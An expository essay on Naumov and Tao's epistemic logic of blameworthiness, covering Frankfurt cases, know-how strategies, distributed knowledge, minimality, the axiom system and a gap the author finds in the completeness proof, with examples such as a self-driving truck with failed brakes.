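# Naumov and Tao's epistemic logic of blameworthiness

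## Why having a way to prevent harm is not enough for blame

Epistemic logic studies reasoning about knowledge. Its formulas can express that one agent knows something, that another does not, or that a group would know it if its members shared what they know. In *An Epistemic Logic of Blameworthiness* (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2020), Naumov and Tao extend such a logic to blame. They ask when an agent or group that had to act on partial information is to blame for an outcome.

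For Naumov and Tao, an agent is anyone or anything that chooses an action, such as a driver or a self-driving truck. A coalition is any set of agents, including a set with one member or none. A coalition is blamable for an outcome if the outcome happened, the coalition knew how to prevent it, and no smaller part of the coalition knew how.

Most of the article's argument depends on the word "knew". In an older and simpler account, the only test for blame is whether the coalition could have prevented the outcome. Naumov and Tao had built a logic on that account two years earlier.

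### The principle of alternative possibilities

The simpler account comes from the principle that a person is morally responsible for an act only if he could have done otherwise. People rely on this principle when they make everyday excuses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) gives the example of Kurt, who steals John's lunch. Blaming Kurt no longer seems right if a bully forced him to do it or someone had brainwashed him. Most Greek, medieval and early modern philosophers took the principle for granted, although the Stoics, Augustine, Aquinas and Hobbes did not.

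The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt named the principle in order to attack it. On the first page of *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) says that it "is false". In his central case, Jones is deciding whether to perform a certain act. Black wants him to perform it but would rather not reveal his involvement, so he waits. Black is good at predicting what Jones will decide. Frankfurt suggests in a footnote that Jones's face had always twitched when he was about to choose one way and never when he was about to choose the other. If Jones is going to decide against the act, Black will force him to perform it by using a threat, a potion or direct tampering with his brain. Jones decides on the act for his own reasons, and Black does not intervene.

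Jones could not have avoided the act. Yet Frankfurt thinks Jones is clearly exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black, because removing Black from the story would change neither what Jones did nor why he did it. Frankfurt would replace the principle with a narrower one that excuses a person who acted *only because* he could not have done otherwise. Someone who acts purely out of terror at a threat still has an excuse, because the threat explains his act.

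Naumov and Tao quote the principle from Frankfurt and say that he discusses its limitations, giving coercion as an example. Frankfurt in fact calls the principle false, and not because of coercion, since he accepts what it implies about the terrified man. Naumov and Tao keep the principle. Frankfurt allows a machine or natural forces to take Black's place, which leaves Jones as the only agent. Jones ends up performing the act whichever way he inclines, so he has no way to prevent it and is not blamable for it under Naumov and Tao's definition.

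The formal language also allows a finer verdict. Its statements describe a whole course of events, including agents' choices, so one of them can be "Jones performed the act unprompted". Jones could have made that statement false by deciding against the act. He is therefore blamable for acting unprompted, though not for the fact that he performed the act. A common defence of the principle, the "flicker of freedom" reply, is similar. As *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* presents it, Black's device must react to some prior sign in Jones, and Jones could have avoided giving that sign, so he still had a slight alternative. Frankfurt grants that it is in a way up to Jones whether he acts on his own, but he thinks this does not help the principle, because Jones performs the same act either way.

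Philosophers still disagree about these stories. Frankfurt's replacement principle suits compatibilists, who hold that people can be responsible even if prior causes fix everything they do. But *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, also by a compatibilist, argues that Frankfurt's stories should not persuade anyone who already believes the original principle. A reader who sides with Frankfurt will find Naumov and Tao's definition too lenient in cases like Jones's. Adding a knowledge condition cannot help, since it only makes blame harder to establish.

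### Blame under perfect information

Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*, turned the principle into a formal logic, using the framework of Marc Pauly's logic of what coalitions can achieve. In their strategic games, every agent acts once, and all act at the same time. A coalition has a strategy to prevent an outcome if its members can choose actions that keep the outcome from happening whatever the other agents do. Under the 2018 definition, a coalition is to blame for an outcome if the outcome happened and the coalition had a strategy to prevent it.

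Naumov and Tao discuss a real case from July 2018 in Muscoy, California, where a four-year-old boy accidentally shot his two-year-old cousin, who died in hospital. The police arrested the girl's grandfather on charges of possession of a firearm by a convicted felon and child endangerment. Naumov and Tao use the charges to separate two ideas of responsibility. The grandfather *guaranteed* that he was breaking the law by having the gun, but nothing he did guaranteed the girl's death. If he is to blame for her death, it is because he could have locked the gun away and did not.

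The formal model has one agent, the grandfather, with two actions, *hide* and *expose*, and two outcomes, *alive* and *dead*. It allows three courses of events, which the authors call plays:

- he hides the gun and the girl lives
- he exposes the gun and the girl lives
- he exposes the gun and the girl dies

The girl may live or die if he exposes the gun, so exposing it did not force her death. But she lives in every play in which he hides it. Hiding the gun was therefore a strategy to prevent her death, and he is blamable in the play where she dies.

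The verdict is easy partly because the model has only one agent. If we add the boy as a second agent, who can pick up the gun or leave it alone, he too has a strategy to prevent the death. The 2018 definition then makes the four-year-old blamable on the same terms as the adult. Any moral difference between them comes from what they understood, which the definition doesn't consider.

In the paper's conclusion, Naumov and Tao name knowledge as the next thing to add to their logic. They write that one can hardly blame people for failing to prevent an outcome if they had a strategy to prevent it but did not know what it was. They also point to the US Model Penal Code, a model criminal statute that the American Law Institute adopted in 1962. By their count, the code has five types of responsibility, depending on what a party knew or should have known.

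The 2020 article returns to the Code for its distinction between "guilty actions" and a "guilty mind". A driver who could have avoided a collision, but could not tell whether braking or accelerating would do it, lacks the guilty mind, and Naumov and Tao think it unlikely that a court would hold her responsible. They cite no case, so the law supports them by analogy only. The analogy is also incomplete, because their logic covers what a party knew but leaves out what it *should* have known. That omitted standard matters most in negligence, and the 2018 paper had tied blameworthiness closely to liability for negligence.

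### Knowing that a code exists and knowing the code

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats knowledge as a requirement separate from the ability to do otherwise. Its example again involves Kurt, who this time takes John's lunch because he reasonably mistakes it for his own. Naumov and Tao focus on a more specific kind of ignorance, not knowing *which* action would have prevented the outcome.

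Suppose a nurse needs a drug from a locked safe for a patient who will come to harm without it. The keypad takes a three-digit code and allows one try. The nurse knows that exactly one of the thousand codes opens the safe, but not which one. In the logic, there are a thousand possible initial states, one for each code that could be correct, and she cannot tell them apart. This is called imperfect information, which means that an agent has to act without being able to distinguish the actual situation from some others.

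In each of the thousand states there is a code that would open the safe, so the nurse has a strategy to prevent the harm. She even knows that she has one. What she lacks is a single code that works in all the states she cannot rule out. Naumov and Tao require exactly that, and they call it a know-how strategy. The two notions differ in the order of two phrases:

- **strategy:** for every state the agent considers possible, there is an action that works
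- **know-how strategy:** there is an action that works for every state the agent considers possible

If the nurse guesses the code wrong and the patient comes to harm, Naumov and Tao would call her responsible but not blamable. If she has the code on a slip of paper, she can rule out all but one of the thousand states, so she is blamable if she still leaves the safe shut.

The condition is narrower than the everyday excuse "I didn't know". It does not excuse Kurt, who took John's lunch by honest mistake. Kurt could not tell whether the lunch was his or John's, but leaving it on the table would have avoided the theft in either case, so he had a know-how strategy even though he never saw a need for one.

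For coalitions, the logic uses distributed knowledge, which is what the members would know if they pooled their information. Say the nurse remembers the first two digits of the code and a pharmacist elsewhere in the building remembers the last. Ten codes fit what she knows and a hundred fit what he knows, but only one fits both. Together they have a know-how strategy that neither has alone, so if the patient comes to harm, the pair is blamable. The definition does not require that they ever spoke, or that either knew the other had the missing digits. The article's own example is more favourable to the idea, because a self-driving car and truck each measure a speed that the other cannot see and can exchange the figures by radio.

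Besides the definition, the article gives axioms, which are formulas from which one derives other formulas by fixed rules. The axioms are sound if they prove only formulas that are true in every play of every game, and complete if they prove all such formulas. One such formula is "If a coalition is blamable for something, that thing is true." Completeness is relative to the definition of blame, so proving it doesn't show whether the definition captures what people mean by blame.

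### How the definition came together

Naumov and Tao added the knowledge condition and the ban on surplus members at different times. Their perfect-information logic, presented in *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*, has neither. They posted a preprint of that paper in September 2018 and published it at the 2019 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

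In November 2018, Naumov and Tao posted a successor, *Blameworthiness in Games with Imperfect Information*, on the preprint server arXiv. It adds the know-how condition and already has its own axioms and a completeness proof. They do not require a blamable coalition to be as small as possible, and they defend this choice by pointing out that, in ordinary English, a headline that blames millennials for the decline of American cheese does not imply that no millennial likes it. As a result, if one nurse is blamable, so is every coalition that includes her, up to the set of all agents.

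Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues (2019), in *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information*, did require minimal groups. They presented their definition at a multiagent systems conference in May 2019, illustrating it with a story in which four visitors together kill a king. Two visitors carry poison (1 and 3 grams) and two carry an antidote (3 and 5 grams). Each gram of one neutralises a gram of the other, and a surplus of 4 grams of either is fatal. All four drop their pills into the king's wine, which leaves 4 grams too much antidote. No visitor could have saved the king alone, but four minimal groups could have: the holder of the 5-gram antidote with any one of the others, or the other three together. The paper then divides responsibility among the visitors using the Shapley value, a standard game theory formula for dividing a joint result by contribution. The holder of the 5-gram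 pill gets half and the others get a sixth each. Naumov and Tao's logic does not assign such shares.

Naumov and Tao describe this definition as combining know-how with minimality, but its printed wording requires less than know-how. Yazdanpanah and colleagues ask for a "uniform" strategy, one in which an agent acts the same way in all states it cannot tell apart, but the strategy needs to succeed only from the state the agents are actually in. A nurse who would enter 472 in all thousand states has a uniform strategy, and that strategy succeeds if the code happens to be 472. Read literally, the definition then counts her as able to open the safe.

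Naumov and Tao also discuss what they present as Frankfurt's scenario, in which a man shoots someone under the influence of medication, and they excuse him. The medication causes the shooting, whereas Frankfurt designed his own case so that the outside force never operates. Excusing the medicated man therefore does not settle whether Jones, the agent in Frankfurt's case, is blameworthy.

Yazdanpanah and colleagues give a procedure for checking responsibility in a given model, but no axioms for blame. The 2020 article puts both conditions into one definition and proves a set of axioms sound and complete for it. Naumov and Tao changed their minds about minimality. They repeat the cheese headline, now as a sign that English sometimes uses "blame" more loosely, and say that the requirement is natural in many settings, including the law. In *Counterfactual and Seeing-to-it Responsibilities in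 Strategic Games* (2023), they returned to the contrast they had drawn from the two charges in the Muscoy case, between guaranteeing an outcome and failing to prevent it. They showed that, under imperfect information, one can define the failure to prevent in terms of the guarantee, but not the other way round.

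## How to test whether an agent or group is to blame

The 2020 definition gives a verdict on one play of one game, so anyone who applies it has to write the game down first. Naumov and Tao set out its parts in their Definition 2. For a concrete case, it is easiest to list them in this order:

1. the agents
2. the possible initial states
3. for each agent, the initial states it cannot tell apart when it acts
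4. the actions that agents can choose
5. the plays, each with an initial state, one action for every agent and an outcome that can follow
6. the plays in which the harmful statement, φ, is true

Every initial state and complete action profile must have at least one outcome. Naumov and Tao (2018) explain in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, an earlier version of the article, that without this rule a coalition might be able to end the game with no outcome, and would then count as able to "prevent" even a tautology. A state and profile can also have several outcomes, as in the Muscoy case, where the girl could live or die if her grandfather left the gun out. The profile then prevents φ only if φ is false in all of them.

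The test itself is item 5 of Definition 3. Let (α, δ, ω) be the actual play, with initial state α, complete action profile δ and outcome ω. Coalition C is blamable for φ, written B_C φ, if three conditions hold:

- **5(a), truth:** φ is true in (α, δ, ω).
- **5(b), know-how:** C has an action profile s such that φ is false in every play (α′, δ′, ω′) with α ∼_C α′ and s =_C δ′.
- **5(c), minimality:** for every proper subset D of C and every action profile s of D, φ is true in some play (α′, δ′, ω′) with α ∼_D α′ and s =_D δ′.

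Here α ∼_C α′ means that no member of C can tell α from α′, and s =_C δ′ means that the members of C act in δ′ as s prescribes. Condition 5(b) requires one plan that would have prevented φ in every state the coalition could not rule out, whatever the other agents did. Condition 5(c) requires that any plan of any smaller part of the coalition could have failed. The only knowledge that counts is what the coalition has before it acts, so a murderer can be blamable for a death without ever learning that the victim died.

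Checking every coalition takes a lot of work because it requires comparing each coalition profile with the plays that fit it. If each agent has m actions, it is either outside the coalition or inside it taking one of those actions, so n agents give (m+1)^n coalition profiles. With two actions each, ten agents give 59,049 profiles and twenty give about 3.5 billion.

Testing one suspected coalition is much quicker. If a group has a know-how strategy, any larger group that contains it has one too, because the new members can act as they like and their knowledge can only rule out more states. For 5(c), it is therefore enough to remove one member at a time. With ten members and two actions each, that leaves 1,024 profiles to check for 5(b) and 5,120 for 5(c). For a single agent, 5(c) needs no checking once φ has happened. The only smaller coalition is the empty one, which has no choices to make,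 so the actual play already shows that it could not prevent φ.

### A truck with failed brakes

Naumov and Tao's main example is a self-driving truck that is approaching an intersection where it has to yield to a car. Its brakes fail, so it turns on flashing lights and broadcasts its speed by radio. The car's human driver, the one who lacked a "guilty mind", sees the lights but has no receiver. Whether slowing down or speeding up will avoid a collision depends on the truck's speed. With the car as the only agent, there are four plays:

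| Truck's speed | Car's action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| low | slows down | the vehicles collide (the actual play) |
| low | speeds up | they miss each other |
| high | slows down | they miss each other |
| high | speeds up | the vehicles collide |

The collision happened, so 5(a) holds. The driver cannot tell whether the truck's speed is high or low, so for 5(b) she needs an action that prevents the collision at both speeds. Speeding up fails if the truck is fast, and slowing down fails if it is slow. She therefore has no know-how strategy and is not blamable.

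Naumov and Tao define Resp_C φ with the same three conditions, but they consider only plays that start from the actual initial state. The driver is still responsible under this definition, because the truck was in fact slow and she would have avoided the collision by speeding up.

A self-driving car in her place that had received the truck's speed by radio could rule out the two rows with high speed. Speeding up works in all the remaining rows, so the car is blamable if it slows down and the vehicles collide.

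Naumov and Tao also define regret. A coalition regrets an outcome if it knows afterwards that the outcome happened and has learned how it could have prevented it. The human driver would regret the collision if she found out later that the truck had been slow, even though she was not to blame.

The wording of φ can also change the verdict, as it did for Frankfurt's Jones. The human driver could have made the statement "the car slowed down and collided with the truck" false at either truck speed by speeding up, since the car would then not have slowed down. She is therefore blamable for this statement, though not for the collision. One of Naumov and Tao's own example statements combines the car's action, the collision and the truck's speed. Including the agent's action in φ in this way makes any agent that had a second action available blamable. For a useful verdict, φ should describe the harm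 and leave out what the suspect did.

### Who counts as an agent

In this example Naumov and Tao treat the truck as part of the surroundings. They do not work out the case where it is an agent, but we can do so by giving it the same two actions as the car. Each row of the table then becomes two plays, for eight in total. The truck's choice does not affect the outcome, because its brakes have failed. The truck does add knowledge, because it can tell high speed from low.

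The driver alone still has no know-how strategy. The truck alone has none either, because it cannot affect the outcome. Together they can rule out high speed, so any profile in which the car speeds up would prevent the collision. Although nothing on the road has changed, driver and truck are therefore blamable as a pair, even though the driver alone is excused and the truck did everything it could to warn her.

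The pair is also blamable without being responsible, which is odd because responsibility differs from blame only in dropping the knowledge requirement. The pair is not minimal under Resp because, from the actual initial state, the driver could have prevented the collision without the truck. For single agents, blame always implies responsibility.

Joint blame also does not distinguish the truck, which had the information, from the driver, who could have used it. *Duty to Warn in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2019) separates these roles with an operator. B_C^D φ is true if φ happened and coalition C knew how coalition D could have prevented it. This requires one plan of action for D that would work in every state C cannot rule out. In the traffic example, the truck knew how the driver could have prevented the collision.

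Naumov and Tao's own example is the killing of Tatiana Tarasoff, a student in Berkeley, in October 1969. Prosenjit Poddar had told his psychologist at the University of California that he intended to buy a gun and murder her. In the model, Poddar's depression peaks in October or November, and he either attacks or does not. Tarasoff's parents can take her on holiday in one of those months. The university can tell which month is dangerous, but the parents cannot. Poddar is blamable because he could have refrained from attacking. The parents are not, because they did not know an October holiday would have saved her. But the university knew how the parents could have prevented her death. The parents sued, and in 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist whose patient presents a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may mean warning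 that person.

The operator covers only part of such a duty. Its definition includes no action by C, so it can be true whether or not C gave a warning or had any way to give one. For example, it is true of the truck, even though the truck flashed its lights and used its radio. Like the 2020 definition, the operator leaves out what C *should* have known, which the court's rule covers.

### Pooled knowledge

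A coalition can tell two states apart if at least one member can. Naumov and Tao illustrate this with four vehicles at a crossing. Cars *a* and *b* have human drivers, while car *c* and truck *t* drive themselves. The light has just turned yellow for *a* and *t*, and it is red for *b* and *c*. Then *c*'s brakes fail, and *t* is too close to stop. The truck and one of the human drivers are blamable together because the coalition can tell apart any states that either of them can.

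The vehicles can still cross safely in the order *a*, *c*, *t*, *b* if *c* speeds up and *t* slows down. Car *c* needs to know *a*'s speed to avoid getting ahead of it, and truck *t* needs to know *b*'s speed to cross before it. Because buildings block the view, *c* can measure only *b*'s speed and *t* can measure only *a*'s. Neither has a know-how strategy alone, but they have one together, so they are blamable as a pair if there is a collision. The coalition of all four vehicles is not blamable, because *c* and *t* could have prevented the collision without the other two.

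An invented case isolates the effect of pooling information. Ann and Bill each see one bit, 0 or 1, that the other cannot see. Each then chooses 0 or 1, and harm follows unless each chooses the bit the other sees. Suppose Ann sees 0 and Bill sees 1. Ann should choose 1 and Bill should choose 0, but they make a different pair of choices and the harm happens. Their pooled information rules out every state but the actual one, in which "Ann 1, Bill 0" prevents the harm. Neither could have prevented it alone, because whatever one chose, the other could have chosen wrongly. Under the 2020 definition, the pair is blamable.

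Yet neither of them had any reason to pick the right number. Suppose they cannot communicate but agreed beforehand on a rule, such as "play your own bit". That rule avoids the harm in two of the four possible states. No rule does better, because whatever Ann plays after seeing her bit is right for only one of Bill's two possible bits.

Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*, give a basic formula under which a group is responsible only if there was an action profile that *every* member knew would prevent the outcome. They consider distributed (pooled) knowledge too weak a ground for blame, and common knowledge, in which everyone knows the plan, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on, too strong a requirement. Ann doesn't know that the plan "Ann 1, Bill 0" works, because it would fail if Bill sees 0, and she cannot rule that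 out. The pair is therefore not responsible under this formula. Neither are *c* and *t* at the crossing if they have not exchanged speeds.

Whether Ann and Bill deserve blame seems to depend on whether they *could* have told each other what they saw, but neither definition includes this condition. If they sat in sealed rooms, the 2020 verdict is too harsh. If *c* and *t* had a working radio link and did not use it, Gladyshev and colleagues' formula is too lenient, because it treats ignorance they could easily have remedied as an excuse.

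Ågotnes and Wáng (2016), in *Resolving Distributed Knowledge*, warn against reading "distributed knowledge" as what a group could learn by talking. For example, two agents can have distributed knowledge that *p* is true and agent 1 does not know *p*, but agent 1 can never come to know this, since learning *p* would make it false. Ågotnes and Wáng therefore use a separate operator for what is true after the members have shared all their information. *Group knowledge and individual introspection* (2023) instead defines distributed knowledge as what members come to know through communication and full sharing.

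For plain facts such as a collision, this distinction makes little difference to blame. If Ann and Bill shared everything they knew, both would know the plan. But Ågotnes and Wáng assume that some mechanism for sharing exists, and disputes about blame are often about whether one did. To represent the sharing, the modeller would have to make sending a message an action in an earlier step, and the 2020 games have only one step.

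### What minimality changes

Condition 5(c) matters most when several agents could each have stopped the harm alone. Suppose a thief has to pass through two doors, each with a guard who can lock it. Both guards leave their doors open and the thief gets in. Each guard had a know-how strategy, so each is blamable under the 2020 definition, but the pair is not, because either guard could have stopped the thief alone. The 2018 version lacks 5(c), so under it the pair is blamable too.

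The verdicts reverse when preventing the harm takes both agents. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) describe the procedure for launching American Minuteman II nuclear missiles. After the President orders a launch, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, and the keys are 12 feet apart so that nobody can turn both. If the launch is the harm, the officers are in the guards' position, because either can stop it. If the harm is instead that an ordered retaliatory launch fails, neither officer could have prevented that alone, but the two together could have.

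| Coalition | Theft, 2018 version | Theft, 2020 definition | Failed launch, either version |
|---|---|---|---|
| one guard or officer | blamable | blamable | not blamable |
| both together | blamable | not blamable | blamable |

Under the 2020 definition, the two guards are not blamable as a pair, but this does not excuse either of them individually. In the failed launch, by contrast, no individual is blamable. Naumov and Tao call this a responsibility gap in their 2025 paper, where they consider only single agents.

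Blaming the pair fills the gap, but the pair can include an officer who followed orders. If one officer turned her key as ordered and the other refused, both still belong to the blamable pair, because 5(b) concerns what the coalition could have done, not what each member did. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) describes blaming the minimal group as the standard approach to group responsibility, but objects that group responsibility diffuses blame where individuals should be accountable.

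A designer can also avoid the gap by ensuring that several agents could each stop any given harm alone, like the guards. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, call this "peer k-oversight", meaning that every harmful outcome has at least k agents who are individually responsible for it. In their example, six factories dump waste one after another into three lakes. Each factory borders two lakes, and each lake borders four factories. The fish in a lake die only if all four dump there. Three AI agents each control two factories, one from the first three and one from the last three.

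After three dumps, at most one lake can have received two loads, and only that lake is still in danger. Two of the remaining factories border it, and both would have to dump there to kill the fish. Different agents control those factories, so if the fish die, two agents could each have saved them. Mohsen and Naumov also prove that if any division of control achieves k-oversight, a division among just k agents does too.

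Their model assumes that agents can see all earlier decisions. Suppose instead that each agent sees only its own. After the first three dumps, no agent then knows that its remaining factory borders the lake in danger, and if it doesn't, the agent can't save the fish. If the fish die, two agents are still responsible, but neither is individually blamable because neither had a know-how strategy.

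## How to reason about knowledge and blame with the axioms

One can use the axioms to derive statements about knowledge and blame that are true in every play of every game, without describing a particular game.

Naumov and Tao build their formulas from atomic statements with "not", "if … then", K_C and B_C. K_C φ means that coalition C knew, before anyone acted, that φ would be true. K̄_C φ is short for ¬K_C ¬φ and means that C could not rule φ out. The large ⋁ means "or" over all the coalitions listed under it.

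### The eight axioms and three rules

Besides the tautologies of ordinary propositional logic, there are eight axioms:

| Axiom | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | K_C φ → φ and B_C φ → φ | Whatever a coalition knows or is blamable for is true. |
| Distributivity | K_C(φ → ψ) → (K_C φ → K_C ψ) | A coalition that knows φ, and knows that φ implies ψ, also knows ψ. |
| Negative Introspection | ¬K_C φ → K_C ¬K_C φ | A coalition that does not know something knows that it does not. |
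| Monotonicity | K_C φ → K_D φ, if C ⊆ D | A coalition knows everything that any part of it knows. |
| Minimality | B_C φ → K_C ¬B_D φ, if C ⊊ D | A blamable coalition knows that no larger coalition containing it is blamable for the same thing. |
| None to Blame | ¬B_∅ φ | The empty coalition is never blamable. |
| Joint Blameworthiness | K̄_C B_C φ ∧ K̄_D B_D ψ → (φ ∨ ψ → ⋁_{E⊆C∪D} B_E(φ ∨ ψ)), if C ∩ D = ∅ | If C cannot rule out being blamable for φ, D cannot rule out being blamable for ψ, and φ or ψ happens, then some part of C and D together is blamable for "φ or ψ". |
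| Knowledge and Blameworthiness | K_C(φ → ψ) ∧ K̄_D B_D ψ → (φ → ⋁_{E⊆C∪D} B_E φ) | If C knows that φ implies ψ, D cannot rule out being blamable for ψ, and φ happens, then some part of C and D together is blamable for φ. |

Three rules produce new theorems from old ones:

- **Modus Ponens:** from φ and φ → ψ, infer ψ.
- **Necessitation:** from φ, infer K_C φ.
- **Substitution:** from φ ↔ ψ, infer B_C φ → B_C ψ.

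Necessitation applies only to theorems. The assumption that the vehicles collided does not imply that the driver knew they would. Naumov and Tao therefore allow only Modus Ponens in derivations from extra assumptions.

The knowledge axioms are the standard ones for distributed knowledge. Joint Blameworthiness applies, for example, to a building with a north and a south door, each with its own guard who knows how to keep a thief from using it. If the thief gets in through either door, some part of the pair is blamable for "the thief got in". Here the whole pair is blamable, because neither guard could secure both doors. The axiom requires that the two coalitions not overlap, because a shared member might need to do two things at once. For example, a guard who has time to lock only one door can prevent entry through either door, but not through both.

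The Knowledge and Blameworthiness axiom holds because preventing ψ also prevents anything that cannot happen without ψ. Suppose the car knows that nobody will be hurt unless the vehicles collide, and it cannot rule out being blamable for a collision. If someone is hurt, the car is also blamable for the injury. In general, the axiom implies only that some part of the coalition is blamable, because fewer agents may be enough to prevent the narrower harm.

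### A derivation in full

Naumov and Tao derive the following theorem on the way to their Lemma 21:

K̄_C B_C φ → (φ → B_C φ)

If a coalition cannot rule out that it will be blamable for φ, and φ happens, then it is blamable for φ. The proof has six steps:

1. For every proper subset D of C, Minimality gives B_D φ → K_D ¬B_C φ.
2. Monotonicity gives K_D ¬B_C φ → K_C ¬B_C φ. Together with step 1, this yields B_D φ → K_C ¬B_C φ.
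3. Contraposition turns this into K̄_C B_C φ → ¬B_D φ, because K̄_C B_C φ is short for ¬K_C ¬B_C φ.
4. Knowledge and Blameworthiness, with C for both coalitions and φ for both formulas, gives K_C(φ → φ) ∧ K̄_C B_C φ → (φ → ⋁_{D⊆C} B_D φ).
5. Since φ → φ is a tautology, Necessitation gives K_C(φ → φ). We can therefore drop it from step 4, leaving K̄_C B_C φ → (φ → ⋁_{D⊆C} B_D φ).
6. By step 3, no proper subset of C is blamable. The only remaining option in step 5 is C itself, which gives the theorem.

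The theorem also implies that if φ happened and C is not blamable for it, C knew in advance that it would not be blamable. The human driver in the truck example knew before she chose a pedal that nobody could blame her individually for a collision. This is a little uncomfortable, since an agent that knows it lacks a know-how strategy also knows it has an excuse.

The same two axioms about blame make the Substitution rule redundant. Suppose φ and ψ are provably equivalent and C is blamable for φ. By the Knowledge and Blameworthiness axiom, some part of C is blamable for ψ. If this were a proper part of C, some part of it would be blamable for φ by the same axiom, which Minimality rules out. So C itself is blamable for ψ.

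### Defining know-how from blame

Naumov and Tao write □_C φ for "C had a know-how strategy to achieve φ". Blame is easy to define from this operator: C is blamable for φ if φ is true, □_C ¬φ is true, and □_D ¬φ is false for every proper subset D of C. Naumov and Tao also found a definition in the other direction, which they call perhaps unexpected:

□_C φ ≡ K_C φ ∨ ⋁_{D⊆C} K̄_D B_D ¬φ

A coalition had a know-how strategy to achieve φ exactly when either it knew that φ would be true anyway or some part of it could not rule out being blamable for φ being false.

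Suppose the right-hand side is true. If C knew that φ would be true, any actions would do. Otherwise, some part D of C could not rule out being blamable for ¬φ. So in some state that D could not tell apart from the actual one, D had a plan for achieving φ that worked in every state D could not distinguish from it. Those states include the actual one, so the plan works there too, however the other members of C act.

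Suppose C had a know-how strategy to achieve φ but did not know that φ would be true. Then φ is false in some play from a state that C could not rule out. Let D be a minimal subset of C that had a know-how strategy to achieve φ. In the play where φ is false, D is blamable for ¬φ. Since D could not rule out that play, K̄_D B_D ¬φ is true.

The last step needs a smallest suitable D, so the set of agents must be finite. Suppose infinitely many agents each have a button, and a disaster happens unless infinitely many of them press it. A coalition can then prevent the disaster exactly when it is infinite. Every infinite coalition contains a smaller infinite one, so none is minimal and nobody is blamable. The right-hand side of the identity is therefore false, although all the agents together had a know-how strategy. With infinitely many agents, the "or" over all subcoalitions would also not be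 a finite formula. The 2018 version, *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, lacks the minimality condition and does not need to limit the number of agents.

### How the completeness proof works

Naumov and Tao prove completeness by building a counterexample. If φ does not follow from a set of assumptions X, they construct a game with a play in which everything in X is true and φ is false.

The construction uses *maximal consistent sets* of formulas, which contain no contradiction but would contain one if any other formula were added. For every formula in the language, such a set contains either the formula or its negation, so it can serve as a full description of a play. In simpler logics of knowledge, each of these sets becomes a state, and an agent cannot tell two states apart if they contain the same formulas about what that agent knows.

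This fails for distributed knowledge. Two sets can contain the same statements about what Ann knows and what Bill knows, but different statements about what the two know together. If these sets were states, neither Ann nor Bill could tell them apart, so the pair could not either. But what they know together would differ between the states, which contradicts the definition of distributed knowledge.

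Naumov and Tao therefore arrange the sets in a tree. Each node ends in a maximal consistent set, and a coalition labels each edge. A new node may follow an edge labelled C only if its set contains everything that C knows at the previous node. An agent cannot distinguish two nodes if it belongs to the coalition on every edge of the path between them. A tree has only one path between any two nodes, so if neither Ann nor Bill can distinguish two nodes, both belong to every coalition on that path. Everything they know together at one node is then also known to them together at the other.

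The nodes are the outcomes of the game, and its initial states are groups of nodes that all the agents together cannot tell apart. Each agent acts by "voting" for one formula. The only constraint votes impose is that if □_C φ is in the set at a node and all members of C vote for φ, the play can end at that node only if φ is also in the set.

Two lemmas show that votes work as strategies should. If □_C φ is in the set at the end of a play, then voting for φ is a know-how strategy for C (Lemma 33). If ¬□_C φ is in the set, then for any votes C could cast, there is a play that C cannot rule out in which C casts those votes and φ is false (Lemma 34).

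These lead to the truth lemma (Lemma 38), by which a formula is true in a play exactly when it belongs to the set at the play's final node. The proof is by induction on the length of the formula, and the identity for □ handles formulas about blame. Theorem 1 then follows. If φ does not follow from X, then X together with ¬φ is consistent. Naumov and Tao extend this set to a maximal consistent set, put that at the root of the tree and take a play that ends there. The theorem is called strong completeness because X can be infinite.

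### A missing axiom

The proof in the accepted manuscript, dated 24 March 2020, has a gap. Lemma 36 is meant to show that the constructed game has an outcome for every initial state and complete action profile, as Definition 2 requires. But Naumov and Tao show that an initial state has an outcome only for the profile in which every agent votes for the tautology ⊤.

The printed axioms are incomplete for the games in Definition 2, so the problem is not just in the wording of the proof. For example, the axioms cannot prove ¬B_C ⊤, which means that C is not blamable for a tautology such as "the vehicles collided or they did not". This formula is true in every play of every game, since whatever C does leads to some outcome, and the tautology is true there.

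To check this, take a single agent *a* with two actions, "go" and "stop". "Go" has one outcome and "stop" has none, so Definition 2 excludes this game. There is only one play. If we apply Definition 3 to it anyway, *a* is blamable for every true statement, because "stop" would have prevented it by leaving no play at all. In this game:

- K_C φ has the same truth value as φ, for either coalition.
- B_a φ has the same truth value as φ.
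- B_∅ φ is always false.

If we replace the operators accordingly, all eight axioms become propositional tautologies. For example, Minimality becomes "if false, then …", and Joint Blameworthiness has a false premise because one of two non-overlapping coalitions must be empty. The three rules preserve tautologies, so every theorem also becomes a tautology. But ¬B_a ⊤ becomes ¬⊤, which is false, so it is not a theorem, and Theorem 1 fails for it. The argument extends to any number of agents if we read B_C φ as φ when C has one member and as false otherwise.

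The printed axioms also cannot prove K_C φ → ¬B_C φ, although one would expect a coalition not to be blamable for something it knew would happen whatever anyone did. They cannot prove it because it becomes φ → ¬φ in the "stop" game. If the missing formula, ¬B_C ⊤, is added as an axiom, K_C φ → ¬B_C φ follows from Knowledge and Blameworthiness, because if C knew φ and were blamable for φ, some part of C would be blamable for ⊤, which the new axiom rules out.

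Naumov and Tao included this axiom in the 2018 version under the name "Blamelessness of Truth". Their proof of the lemma that corresponds to Lemma 36 has two paragraphs. The first is nearly the same as in 2020, and the second uses the axiom to reach every other profile. The 2020 manuscript lacks both the axiom and the second paragraph.

Restoring the axiom for every coalition repairs the proof:

1. Write ⊥ for a contradiction. By the identity, □_A ⊥ means that the set A of all agents knew ⊥, or that some coalition D could not rule out being blamable for ¬⊥.
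2. Truth rules out the first option. For the second, ¬⊥ is equivalent to ⊤, and the restored axiom with Necessitation gives K_D ¬B_D ⊤. So ¬□_A ⊥ is a theorem and belongs to every maximal consistent set.
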